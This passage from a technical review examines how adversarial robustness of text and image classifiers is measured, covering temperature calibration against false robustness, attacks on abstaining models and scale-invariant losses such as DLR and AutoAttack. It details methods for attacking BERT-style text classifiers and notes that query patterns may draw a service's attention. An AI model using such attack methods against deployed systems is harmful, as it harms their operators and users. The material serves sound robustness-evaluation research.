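Calibration failed on the underconfident model. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug barely moved, from 32.18% to 31.52%, and only the search brought it down to 21.98%. (The paper gives the same 31.52%, with the same standard deviation, for BAE, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. Mean confidence after calibration was 50.00004%, which confirms that the fit hadn't worked.)

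Raina and colleagues suggest that the temperature is hard to fit because the right value for an underconfident model lies between 0 and 1, a narrower range than the one above 1. A flat loss curve seems a simpler explanation. A confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a lead of about 0.000003 logits, where the slope of the loss with respect to temperature is about 0.0000014. With their learning rate of 0.01 and limit of 5,000 steps, plain gradient descent would move the temperature by less than 0.0001, but it needs to fall to roughly a millionth. Trying powers of ten would have found the right region in a few evaluations.

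Trying a few powers of ten would help the temperature search too. If a model's logits are so large that its confidence is still saturated at temperature 10, accuracy under attack will be about the same at 1 and 10, and the program will search below 1, where saturation is worse.

The search takes far more computation than calibration because it has to rerun the attack for every temperature it tries. It might also draw attention to someone testing a model through a commercial interface, since it sends many similar queries, while calibration sends only ordinary text. Raina and colleagues recommend calibration as the minimum for every robustness evaluation.

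Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary model had exposed the false robustness of defensive distillation in image classifiers, but this method worked poorly here. DDi-AT kept 52.47% accuracy on TextFooler texts that fooled the ordinary DeBERTa, only slightly below its 56.54% under direct attack and far above the 18.36% after calibration. These attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so many of their texts have probably only just crossed the ordinary model's decision boundary.

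### Does a high training temperature give real robustness?

Raina and colleagues also propose a defence, which is to train at a high temperature and then use the model at temperature 1. Xuan and colleagues later made a similar proposal for images, but Raina and colleagues calibrated their models before attacking them. These are their results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, with gradient normalization in every case:

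| Accuracy | Trained at 1, calibrated | Trained at 200, not calibrated | Trained at 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.56% | 87.55% | 87.55% |
| BAE | 32.40% | 38.87% | 35.83% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 56.62% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 61.01% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 67.20% | 35.18% |

Under TextFooler, calibration removes nearly four-fifths of the apparent gain and leaves about 8 points, which Raina and colleagues regard as genuine. They could be right, since the training temperature, unlike later rescaling, affects the model's decisions.

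But their explanation for it is weak. They observe that training at a high temperature pushes the logits further apart, and argue that an attacker therefore has to cover more distance. Multiplying the logits by 100 also pushes them further apart, and their own experiments show that this gives no protection.

The gain also varies between data sets. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a training temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.43% to 9.17%. On AGNews, a temperature of 20 lowered it from 29.46% to 23.50%, although with about a tenth of the training data it rose from 32.33% to 38.33%. On Emotions, a temperature of 20 gave no gain under TextFooler, and a temperature of 200 lowered accuracy on unaltered tweets by 7 points.

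Raina and colleagues also tested the model trained at 200 on TextFooler texts that had fooled an ordinary model, and its accuracy was 46.90%. This is weak evidence, because the same check had failed to expose DDi-AT.

Running the temperature search on these models would be a better test, because the researchers report only calibration for them and warn that the fit is sensitive to its settings. A hard-label attack would be better still, because the choice of temperature cannot affect it. According to Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) in *Confidence Elicitation*, such attacks on text usually replace many words at once until the answer changes, then bring the text closer to the original while checking that the answer stays wrong.

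### Who has taken up the test?

The clearest follow-up to the work of Raina and colleagues is *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), which compares defences for text classifiers across six data sets and ranks training at temperature 10 near the top. Wang and Lin cite the earlier work and credit the method with counteracting false robustness. But they ran TextFooler and a similar attack, TextBugger, at TextAttack's default settings, and they don't describe recalibrating the models first, which would have tested for false robustness.

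Both papers include the same film-review data, so their results for TextFooler can be set side by side:

| Model | Raina and colleagues, calibrated: trained at 1, then 10 | Wang and Lin, default attack: ordinary, then trained at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01%, 25.88% | 3.94%, 35.27% |
| RoBERTa | 17.01%, 21.96% | 6.75%, 42.40% |
| DeBERTa | 18.79%, 23.23% | 9.94%, 47.84% |

The gain is 4 to 5 points with calibration and 31 to 38 points without it. The papers' models were trained differently, as the gap between their starting figures shows, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, most of Wang and Lin's gain would probably vanish if they recalibrated their models.

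Wang and Lin's top-ranked method is a variant that adjusts the temperature for each example:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With two classes it can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the temperature always lies between 10 and 10.35. So small an adjustment seems unlikely to improve robustness, and the extra 1.6 points for DeBERTa on film reviews may be due to chance. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

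No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat or refute the recalibration experiment, but Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* that some ways of measuring robustness in language processing need reassessment. Attacks that rely on probabilities remain in common use. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) judges its defence by accuracy under TextFooler, PWWS and two other attacks, and *WADBERT* (2026), a detector of attacks on websites, uses TextFooler and BAE, among others.

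A mathematical guarantee avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any search. *S-GBT* (2026) develops certified protection against word substitutions for two older types of network. It also reports accuracy under PWWS and two other attacks, and those measured accuracies need the same check as the ones in other papers.

### Where the test applies

Recalibration requires the model's logits or precise log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant that softmax ignores. Rounded probabilities are not enough, because if a service returns 1.0000 for one class and 0.0000 for the other, no temperature can recover the gap between their logits. A developer testing their own classifier has the logits, but an outsider often has much less. Formento and colleagues note that widely used commercial language models may return only text, so their attack prompts the model to state its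 confidence.

Raina and colleagues tested only encoder models, partly because these were more accurate than generative models on most of their tasks. On CoLA, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 60.25% without examples and 78.57% with five, while DeBERTa scored 83.70%.

Generative models can be overconfident classifiers too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the calibration of language models used as content moderators and found best-fitting temperatures from 5.7 for Mistral-7B to 8.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Calibration cut Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error from 0.194 to 0.051. These figures don't show whether this much overconfidence would keep an attack from finding errors. The ordinary encoders were also overconfident, but they lost almost no measured robustness when Raina and colleagues recalibrated them.

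## How should a model that may decline to answer be tested?

Robust accuracy ignores confidence because it is defined for classifiers that must answer every input. Many deployed systems can abstain, which means giving no answer and perhaps passing the case to a person. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, an error reaches the user only when confidence is high enough, so the measure of robustness should include confidence.

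### The threshold and the error that counts

A model that may decline to answer usually does so when its confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. (The logit-threshold detector described earlier instead rejects inputs whose top logit is too high.) Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. A wrong prediction counts as an error only if its confidence is at least $\tau$.

Suppose a two-class model rejects any picture it classifies with confidence below 0.9, and an attacker changes a picture of a cat until the model classifies it as a dog with confidence 0.51. If the attack stops there, the model rejects the picture and the evaluator records a success for the defence. But the attacker may have used only part of the perturbation budget. If continuing the attack within that budget raises the probability of "dog" to 0.97, the model accepts the picture and gives the wrong answer. The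 first attack stopped too early to reveal this failure.

Carlini and Wagner's attack with kappa at zero stops early in this way. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 requires a logit lead of $\log 9$, about 2.2. With ten classes, the wrong class needs a lead of $\log 81$, about 4.4, if the other nine share the remaining probability equally, and less if they don't. An evaluator could therefore set kappa to 4.4, so that every image reaching that lead passes the threshold. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of adversarial machine learning, recommends maximum-confidence attacks over minimal perturbations for security testing in general. A model that abstains needs to be tested with high-confidence attacks because it may reject minimally perturbed images for low confidence.

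Temperature can also change whether a model answers. In the earlier example with logits (2, 1, 0), a model with a fixed threshold of 0.9 rejects the input at temperature 1 and answers at temperature 0.1. To compare models fairly, an evaluator has to choose each model's threshold so that all of them reject the same share of unaltered images. With two classes, this cancels the effect of temperature because confidence always rises with the logit gap, unless confidences have rounded to 1. With more classes, temperature can still change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

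The share of unaltered inputs that a model may reject varies between papers. *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* ran its experiments at a false rejection rate of 10% on unaltered images, while the defence discussed below allows a rate of about 1% on correctly classified unaltered images. A model can make fewer errors simply by rejecting more inputs, so the two defences' error rates are not directly comparable.

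### MaxConfidence

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed a way to test such models in a 2018 conference submission, *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*. They plot a "success-fail curve". For every threshold, it shows how often the model answers unaltered images correctly against how often it answers attacked images wrongly, counting only answers that pass the threshold. Suppose a model gives these results on 100 images:

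| Threshold | Unaltered images answered correctly | Attacked images answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 12 |

Each row is one point on the curve, and a better model's curve lies closer to high success and low failure. A developer can choose a threshold based on how harmful errors and abstentions are. Reporting the whole curve also prevents a defence from looking good only because its threshold was carefully chosen.

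One attack can be used to draw the curve at many thresholds. MaxConfidence aims an existing attack, such as PGD, at each wrong class in turn, trying to make that class as probable as possible. It keeps the altered image that gave a wrong class the highest probability. According to CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation of a software library that includes the attack, this gives the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5, provided the underlying optimizer is optimal.

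A class with more than half the probability must be the predicted class. So if an attacker can raise the probability of a wrong class to 0.97 at most, they can make the model fail at every threshold from 0.5 up to 0.97, and at none above, without knowing the threshold in advance.

The argument fails when the threshold is below 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and there are two possible perturbations. The first gives the true class 0.50 and the leading wrong class 0.45, so the model answers correctly. The second gives the true class 0.30, one wrong class 0.40 and another 0.30, so the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. MaxConfidence keeps the first perturbation because 0.45 is higher than 0.40, and therefore misses the failure.

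The proviso about the optimizer matters more in practice, because PGD may not find the best perturbation. MaxConfidence's search can therefore fail even though its objective is right.

Ordinary PGD lowers the true class's probability without controlling which classes gain it. The loss it maximises is higher for an image with 0.02 on the true class and 0.49 on each of two wrong classes (a loss of 3.9) than for one with 0.05 on the true class and 0.93 on a single wrong class (a loss of 3.0). If the model declines to answer when its confidence is below 0.9, only the second image produces a wrong answer.

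Goodfellow's *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) adds that an evaluator should combine attacks image by image. If one attack causes an error only on the first of two images and another only on the second, each has an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both fools the model on both images. Against a model with a confidence threshold, the attacker keeps whichever version of each image gets the more confident wrong answer. An attacker who only wants errors can move computing time to other images as soon as the model gets one wrong, but an attacker who has to pass a threshold should keep working on an image until the wrong answer passes.

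### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to be confident in the right answer on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed teaching it to be unsure of them, so that a threshold can reject them. They call the method CCAT. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack finds a perturbation $\delta$ that makes some wrong class as probable as possible, and the model learns to output

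$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here $e_y$ puts all the probability on the true class, $1/K$ is an equal share for each of the $K$ classes, and $\epsilon$ is the training budget. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, which makes the target fall steeply. With ten classes, the true class's target is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 when the perturbation is a tenth of $\epsilon$, and 0.10, almost the same as every other class, when it is half of $\epsilon$. They hoped the model would keep giving near-equal probabilities for perturbations larger than $\epsilon$ and for kinds of perturbation not used in training.

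They fix the threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly, using 1,000 images held out for the purpose. Because this step uses no attacked images, nobody can tune the threshold to a particular attack. An unfinished draft critique wrongly accused DEEPSEC of such tuning. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6.

Stutz and colleagues then generalize robust test error, which is one minus robust accuracy, to a model that can abstain:

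$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(\tau)}{\sum_i a_i(\tau)}$$

For image $i$, $w_i(\tau)$ is 1 if some permitted version passes the threshold with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. $a_i(\tau)$ is 1 if some permitted version passes with any answer, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. If 990 of 1,000 images have a version that passes, and 396 of those have a version that passes with a wrong answer, the error is 396/990, or 40%. At $\tau = 0$ the model never abstains, and the formula gives the ordinary robust test error.

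To estimate it, they ran seven attacks with many restarts, pooled the results, and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. Most of the attacks maximized the probability of a wrong class. The models they compared with CCAT could also abstain, under the same 1% rule. These are some of the resulting errors, with the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 being the only one used in training:

| Data set and training | Unaltered | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | $L_\infty$, 0.06 | $L_2$, 2 | $L_0$, 10 |
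|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 73.6% |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% |

The adversarial training in the table also used half unaltered and half attacked images. On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack both had trained for, and hardly better at twice the budget. CCAT did better on unaltered images and under other distance measures. It also rejected every "distal" example, which is random noise that an attack has altered to produce high confidence. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model accepted 75.0% of these images, and any accepted answer is a mistake because they have no true class.

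### Stronger attacks on CCAT

When Stutz and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained SVHN model, the best single run gave an error of 52.1%, and pooling all 84 runs raised this only to 56.0%. Against CCAT, the best run gave 23.6%, the next best 13.7%, and the pool 39.1%. They read this as a sign that CCAT is harder to "crack". It also means that different runs found different errors, so further runs would probably have found more.

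CCAT's training is likely to make high-confidence errors hard for an attack to find. It rewards the model for giving nearly the same flat probabilities throughout most of the region around an image, and an attack that starts in a flat region gets little guidance from the gradient. The model may still assign high confidence to a wrong class in small areas that few starting points lead to.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) trained new CCAT models and compared two attacks on them. The first was Stutz and colleagues' version of PGD, which takes a step only if it improves the objective. The second was the High Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack, run with a range of step sizes. The table shows robustness with detection, where higher is better for the defence. "Unseen" attacks are those the model was not trained against.

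| Data set | Earlier PGD, seen | Newer attack, seen | Earlier PGD, unseen | Newer attack, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

Both attacks search for confident wrong answers, so the difference probably comes from how well they search. The results on unseen attacks weaken the case for CCAT the most, because generalizing to such attacks was its main claimed advantage. On SVHN, robustness to them fell from 62.3% to 9.1%.

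The drop from 43.7% to 27.7% overstates how wrong Stutz and colleagues were, because the earlier PGD was only one of their seven attacks. Their pooled error of 68.4% on CIFAR-10 left 31.6% of images without an accepted error, which is much closer to the lower figure. On SVHN, the pool left 60.9%, compared with 45.3% under the newer attack. The newer result would put CCAT's SVHN error at about 55%, roughly level with the adversarial training it had beaten by 17 points. This comparison is rough because the papers trained separate models and may not define the measure identically.

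### Does softRmax keep wrong answers uncertain?

A different proposal changes the function that turns logits into probabilities. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, replace softmax with what they call softRmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\|z - e_i\|^{-2}}{\sum_k \|z - e_k\|^{-2}}$$

Each class $i$ has an anchor point $e_i$, a list of logits with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The closer the model's logits $z$ are to an anchor, the higher that class's probability. When the logits are far from all the anchors, the distances are nearly equal, and so are the probabilities. With two classes, the logits (1.1, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.995, but (100, 0) give it only 0.505, where softmax would give a probability that rounds to 1.

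An attacker can't get high confidence from softRmax by making a logit enormous, as Ozbulak and colleagues did with softmax. But the model will still be confidently wrong if the attacker moves the logits close to a wrong class's anchor, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

Wang and Loog report that softRmax networks misclassify attacked images with low confidence. They tested this on MNIST with one-step, untargeted FGSM attacks. Even at a budget of 100, more than 300 times the largest budget in their other tests, the softRmax network's confidence in its wrong answers was near random guessing. The softmax network's confidence in its wrong answers was 1.

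These attacks did not optimize for high confidence. An untargeted attack only has to lower the true class's probability, and with softRmax it can do so by pushing the logits far from every anchor. Wang and Loog describe this effect and count it as a source of robustness. The low confidence is therefore the expected result of this attack on this network, whether or not a confident error exists nearby.

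They also ran targeted attacks on MNIST, which do raise the probability of one wrong class, but reported accuracy, not confidence. One result suggests that even the accuracies are too high. Their "average-sample" attack shifts an image along the difference between the average picture of its own class and that of the target class, without using the model. For eight of the ten digits, it reduced the softRmax network's accuracy further than the white-box attack did. On pictures of the digit 3, accuracy was 37.8% under the average-sample attack and 51.7% under the white-box one. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could have made the same shift, so the white-box attack had missed errors.

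A fair test would run many attack steps towards each wrong class's anchor and keep the most confident result, as MaxConfidence does. Until someone runs this test, softRmax's low confidence is not a good reason to trust a confidence threshold.

### Attacks that make the model abstain

An attacker may also want the model to reject inputs that it would have answered correctly, for example to overload the people who handle rejected cases. This often takes a smaller change to the model's output than causing a wrong answer. If a two-class model classifies an image correctly with a confidence of 0.95, the correct class has a logit lead of 2.9. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the attacker can make the model abstain by reducing that lead by about 0.75. Causing a wrong answer requires a reduction of 2.9, or 5.1 if the answer must also pass the threshold. Raising the threshold makes it harder to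 cause accepted errors but easier to cause abstentions.

The same trade-off exists if the model abstains by distance instead of confidence. Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Playing it Safe* (2019), study a rule that rejects every input within a distance $\gamma$ of an adversarially trained model's decision boundary. If an image is on the correct side at distance $d$, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least $d + \gamma$ to get a wrong answer accepted, but only about $d - \gamma$ to get the image rejected. Temperature doesn't affect these distances, but the model has to compute the distance to the boundary for every input, which is hard for a deep network.

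RErr does not count forced abstentions as errors, so an attack that made a model reject every altered image would leave RErr no higher than with no attack. CCAT is especially vulnerable to such an attack because it trains the model to be unsure of attacked images. On SVHN, the training target for the true class was 0.41 at a tenth of the perturbation budget, well below the rejection threshold of 0.6.

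The test should also measure the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly under every permitted perturbation. When the confidence threshold $\tau$ is above 0.5, the model answers correctly exactly when the true class's probability is at least $\tau$. The attack must therefore minimize that probability, which PGD on cross-entropy tries to do. Cross-entropy is the right objective for this test as long as its gradient hasn't vanished, though it is a poor one for finding wrong answers that pass the threshold.

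Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack confidence in both directions at once. Their method, ACE, follows these steps for each image:

1. Compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence.
2. If the model's answer is right, change the image to lower the confidence. If it is wrong, change the image to raise it.
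3. If the predicted class changes, halve the perturbation and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, leave the image alone.

Accuracy before abstention can't reveal an attack that changes only a model's confidence, because every predicted class stays the same. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 images, with a confidence of 0.95, and wrong on the other 20, with a confidence of 0.6. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.9, it answers on 80 images and is right on all of them. If an attack swaps the two confidence levels, the model answers on 20 images and is wrong on all of them, but its accuracy before abstention is still 80%.

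Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage by selective risk, the error rate among the inputs that the model answers. They plot it against coverage and average it over all levels of coverage. For an EfficientNetB0 network on ImageNet, a white-box attack raised this average from 6.9% to 55.3%, while accuracy stayed at 77.67%. Almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong. The attack had a budget of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

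In a black-box version, the attacker computed the changes on ten other networks and used only the target model's predicted labels. This raised the average to 18.5% at the same budget. Neither standard adversarial training nor a separately trained rejection mechanism gave significant protection. On CIFAR-10, the error among the answers of SelectiveNet, a network with its own output for deciding when to abstain, rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. Attacking its softmax confidence did slightly more harm than attacking the rejection output.

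ACE needs the correct label of every image, which real attackers often lack, though another accurate model could supply a good guess. Some of its perturbations are also too small to save in an ordinary image file. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the file can't store a change of 0.0005. The white-box attack already raised the EfficientNetB0 average to 29.2% at that budget.

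Average selective risk applies when a user chooses the threshold after the attack to keep a certain share of the answers. A deployed model usually has a threshold set beforehand, so the attack also changes its coverage. Its evaluator needs to know the share of correct answers that the model still gives under attack at that threshold.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* combines errors and abstentions in a "total robust loss", which includes a penalty for rejecting an input. Its defence reduced this loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% under several penalties. The ranking of two defences can depend on the penalty, since a model that rejects nearly everything does well only when the penalty is small.

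## Which attack objectives do not depend on logit scale?

A model that may abstain needs to be tested for confident errors, and an ordinary classifier for any error. In both cases, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss errors when the probabilities are saturated or nearly equal. Dividing the logits by a temperature often helps, but the evaluator has to find a suitable temperature for each model. Several researchers have instead changed the attack's objective so that it depends less on logit scale, or not at all.

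### The margin loss

The simplest replacement is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's objective, without kappa. It is negative when the model is right and positive when the model is wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) shows that, as a result, no correctly classified input can have a higher margin loss than a misclassified one.

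Cross-entropy lacks this property, as an earlier example with invented probabilities showed. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives a real case from CIFAR-10, in which the model classified one altered version of an image correctly at a loss of 1.196 but misclassified another at a lower loss of 1.057. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a two-dimensional example in which maximizing the margin loss finds an error that maximizing cross-entropy misses.

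The gradient of the margin loss is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest wrong logit. No probability multiplies either term, so the gradient doesn't vanish when softmax saturates.

An attack can use logits and still fail on distilled networks, as Carlini and Wagner found with an older attack, JSMA-Z. JSMA-Z weighs changes in every class's logit equally, however unlikely the class, and on a distilled network this can prevent it from changing the image at all.

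The margin loss still scales with the logits. If the first class is the true one, the logits (5, 3, 1) give a loss of −2 and the logits (500, 300, 100) give −200. Unless values overflow or underflow, PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget takes the same steps at any logit scale, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the sign of any gradient entry.

Scale is a bigger problem when it varies between inputs. Suppose a perturbation shrinks the logits from (5, 3, 1) to (0.05, 0.03, 0.01). The margin loss rises from −2 to −0.02, which looks like great progress, but the gap between the top two logits is unchanged relative to their size. An attack on the margin loss can use its whole perturbation budget to shrink the logits this way.

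### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another gap between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If we multiply every logit by a positive number $\alpha$ and add a constant $c$, the constant cancels within each difference and $\alpha$ cancels between top and bottom:

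$$-\frac{(\alpha z_y + c) - (\alpha z_{\max} + c)}{(\alpha z_{\pi_1} + c) - (\alpha z_{\pi_3} + c)} = -\frac{\alpha\,(z_y - z_{\max})}{\alpha\,(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})}$$

For the logits (5, 3, 1) with the first class true, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Scaling the logits to (500, 300, 100) or (0.05, 0.03, 0.01) leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it does not.

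Dividing by the second gap also changes the direction in which the attack pushes. At (5, 3, 1), the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the logits is (−1, 1, 0), while that of DLR is (−0.125, 0.25, −0.125), so half of the downward push falls on the third class. Croce and Hein intended something like this, since the denominator favours points where the first two logits are nearly equal and the third is lower. But if the logits are (5, 3, 2.9), about 95% of the downward push falls on the third class. DLR may therefore give a poor attack direction when several wrong classes have nearly equal logits.

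DLR cannot be computed with only two classes because there is no third logit. Substituting the second logit would make the loss −1 for every correct prediction and 1 for every wrong one, so the gradient would be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) got zero gradients from cross-entropy when attacking classifiers that tell marked from unmarked ballot spaces, and solved the problem by keeping only the numerator of DLR. This numerator is the margin loss, so its value depends on logit scale. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) made the same change after a cross-entropy attack failed to bring one network to 0% accuracy even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image.

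The targeted form pushes towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may itself be the third-ranked class. In that case, the old denominator would make the loss equal −1 however close the target's logit was to the largest logit. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this, but it requires at least four classes.

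### AutoAttack

DLR is part of AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses. Its four components are:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD on targeted DLR, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes. These are the classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image, so on CIFAR-10 they include every wrong class.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes.
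- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An input counts as robust only if all four components fail on it.

APGD differs from ordinary PGD mainly in setting its step size automatically. Its first steps are twice the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The number of steps is the only setting left to the evaluator, so a badly chosen step size can't weaken the attack.

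Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and one on MNIST from 64.25% to 0.00%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the developers had found using PGD with 180 restarts.

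Part of the improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy. Over the 43 models with an $L_\infty$ budget, average robust accuracy under untargeted APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. DLR was also safer than the margin loss, which was up to 21 points worse on a single model and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for an $L_2$ budget.

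Trying every target class can matter even more than scale invariance. One CIFAR-10 network kept 48.41% accuracy under untargeted DLR and only 35.93% under the targeted version, although both losses are invariant to logit scale. Outside MNIST, the targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 models. Scale invariance therefore does not explain all of AutoAttack's large corrections.

Plain PGD still gives much higher accuracy figures than AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its own CIFAR-10 defence kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

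### Overconfident and underconfident models

As with the underconfident text classifiers, logits that are too small can weaken an attack on images. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to be robust. Two were overconfident, one by Mustafa and colleagues and one by Ding and colleagues. Their mean confidence on unaltered images was 0.948, compared with 0.666 for the models with ordinary confidence. Two others, one by Jin and Rinard and one by Pang and colleagues, never gave any class a probability above 0.51. Their logits were close to zero, so the loss hardly changed from one attack step to the next.

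For all four models, PGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy more than 7 points higher than stronger attacks did. The estimates for the other 15 were considerably more accurate. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that both overconfidence and underconfidence distort the assessment. However, four models is a small sample, and some were unusual in other ways, such as the geometry of their input gradients.

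Their remedy is a loss called Jitter. It divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by a constant before applying softmax:

$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}\left(\alpha \, \frac{z}{\|z\|_\infty}\right), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

The attack then adds random noise to $\hat{z}$ and pushes the result as far as possible from the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It adds noise because untargeted attacks kept pushing images towards the same few classes, such as cats towards dogs. Once an image fools the model, the loss also favors smaller perturbations.

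Multiplying the logits by a positive constant leaves $\hat{z}$ unchanged, but adding a constant to them does not. For example, the logits (5, 3, 1) give the first class a value of 0.98 in $\hat{z}$. Adding 1,000 to each logit lowers that value to 0.34, although the model's softmax probabilities stay the same. Neither operation changes DLR.

The table gives accuracy under APGD with four different losses. The last model, by Carmon and colleagues, had ordinary confidence.

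| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa (overconfident) | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Ding (overconfident) | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Jin and Rinard (underconfident) | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Pang (underconfident) | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Carmon | 61.73% | 60.61% | 60.88% | 60.08% |

Jitter was the strongest of the four objectives on all 19 models, typically by about half a percentage point. On Jin and Rinard's model, most of its advantage over cross-entropy came from rescaling the logits, which alone lowered accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Adding Jitter's noise lowered accuracy further, to 7.54%.

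Large logits explain the results on Ding's model less well. If they had been the obstacle, DLR should have beaten cross-entropy, but it did slightly worse. Jitter's success on that model probably comes from the noise, since Schwinn and colleagues found that DLR never caused an image to be misclassified as a car or a truck, while Jitter caused misclassifications into a wider range of classes. Jitter still left the model with 47.85% accuracy under attack, and Croce and Hein had already measured 41.44% with the full AutoAttack.

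### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss can mislead an attack even when a model's logits are of ordinary size. One part of its gradient raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class, and the other lowers the logit of the true class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes models on which one part is much larger than the other and sends the attack in a poor direction.

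They illustrate this with an input that is a single number, starting at 0, which the attacker can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers both logits, but the true class's logit falls faster, so the margin loss rises. The attack therefore moves to +2, where the model still classifies the input correctly. The adversarial example is at −2, where the wrong class's logit has risen above the true class's. An attack that only tried to raise the wrong class's logit would have moved left and found it.

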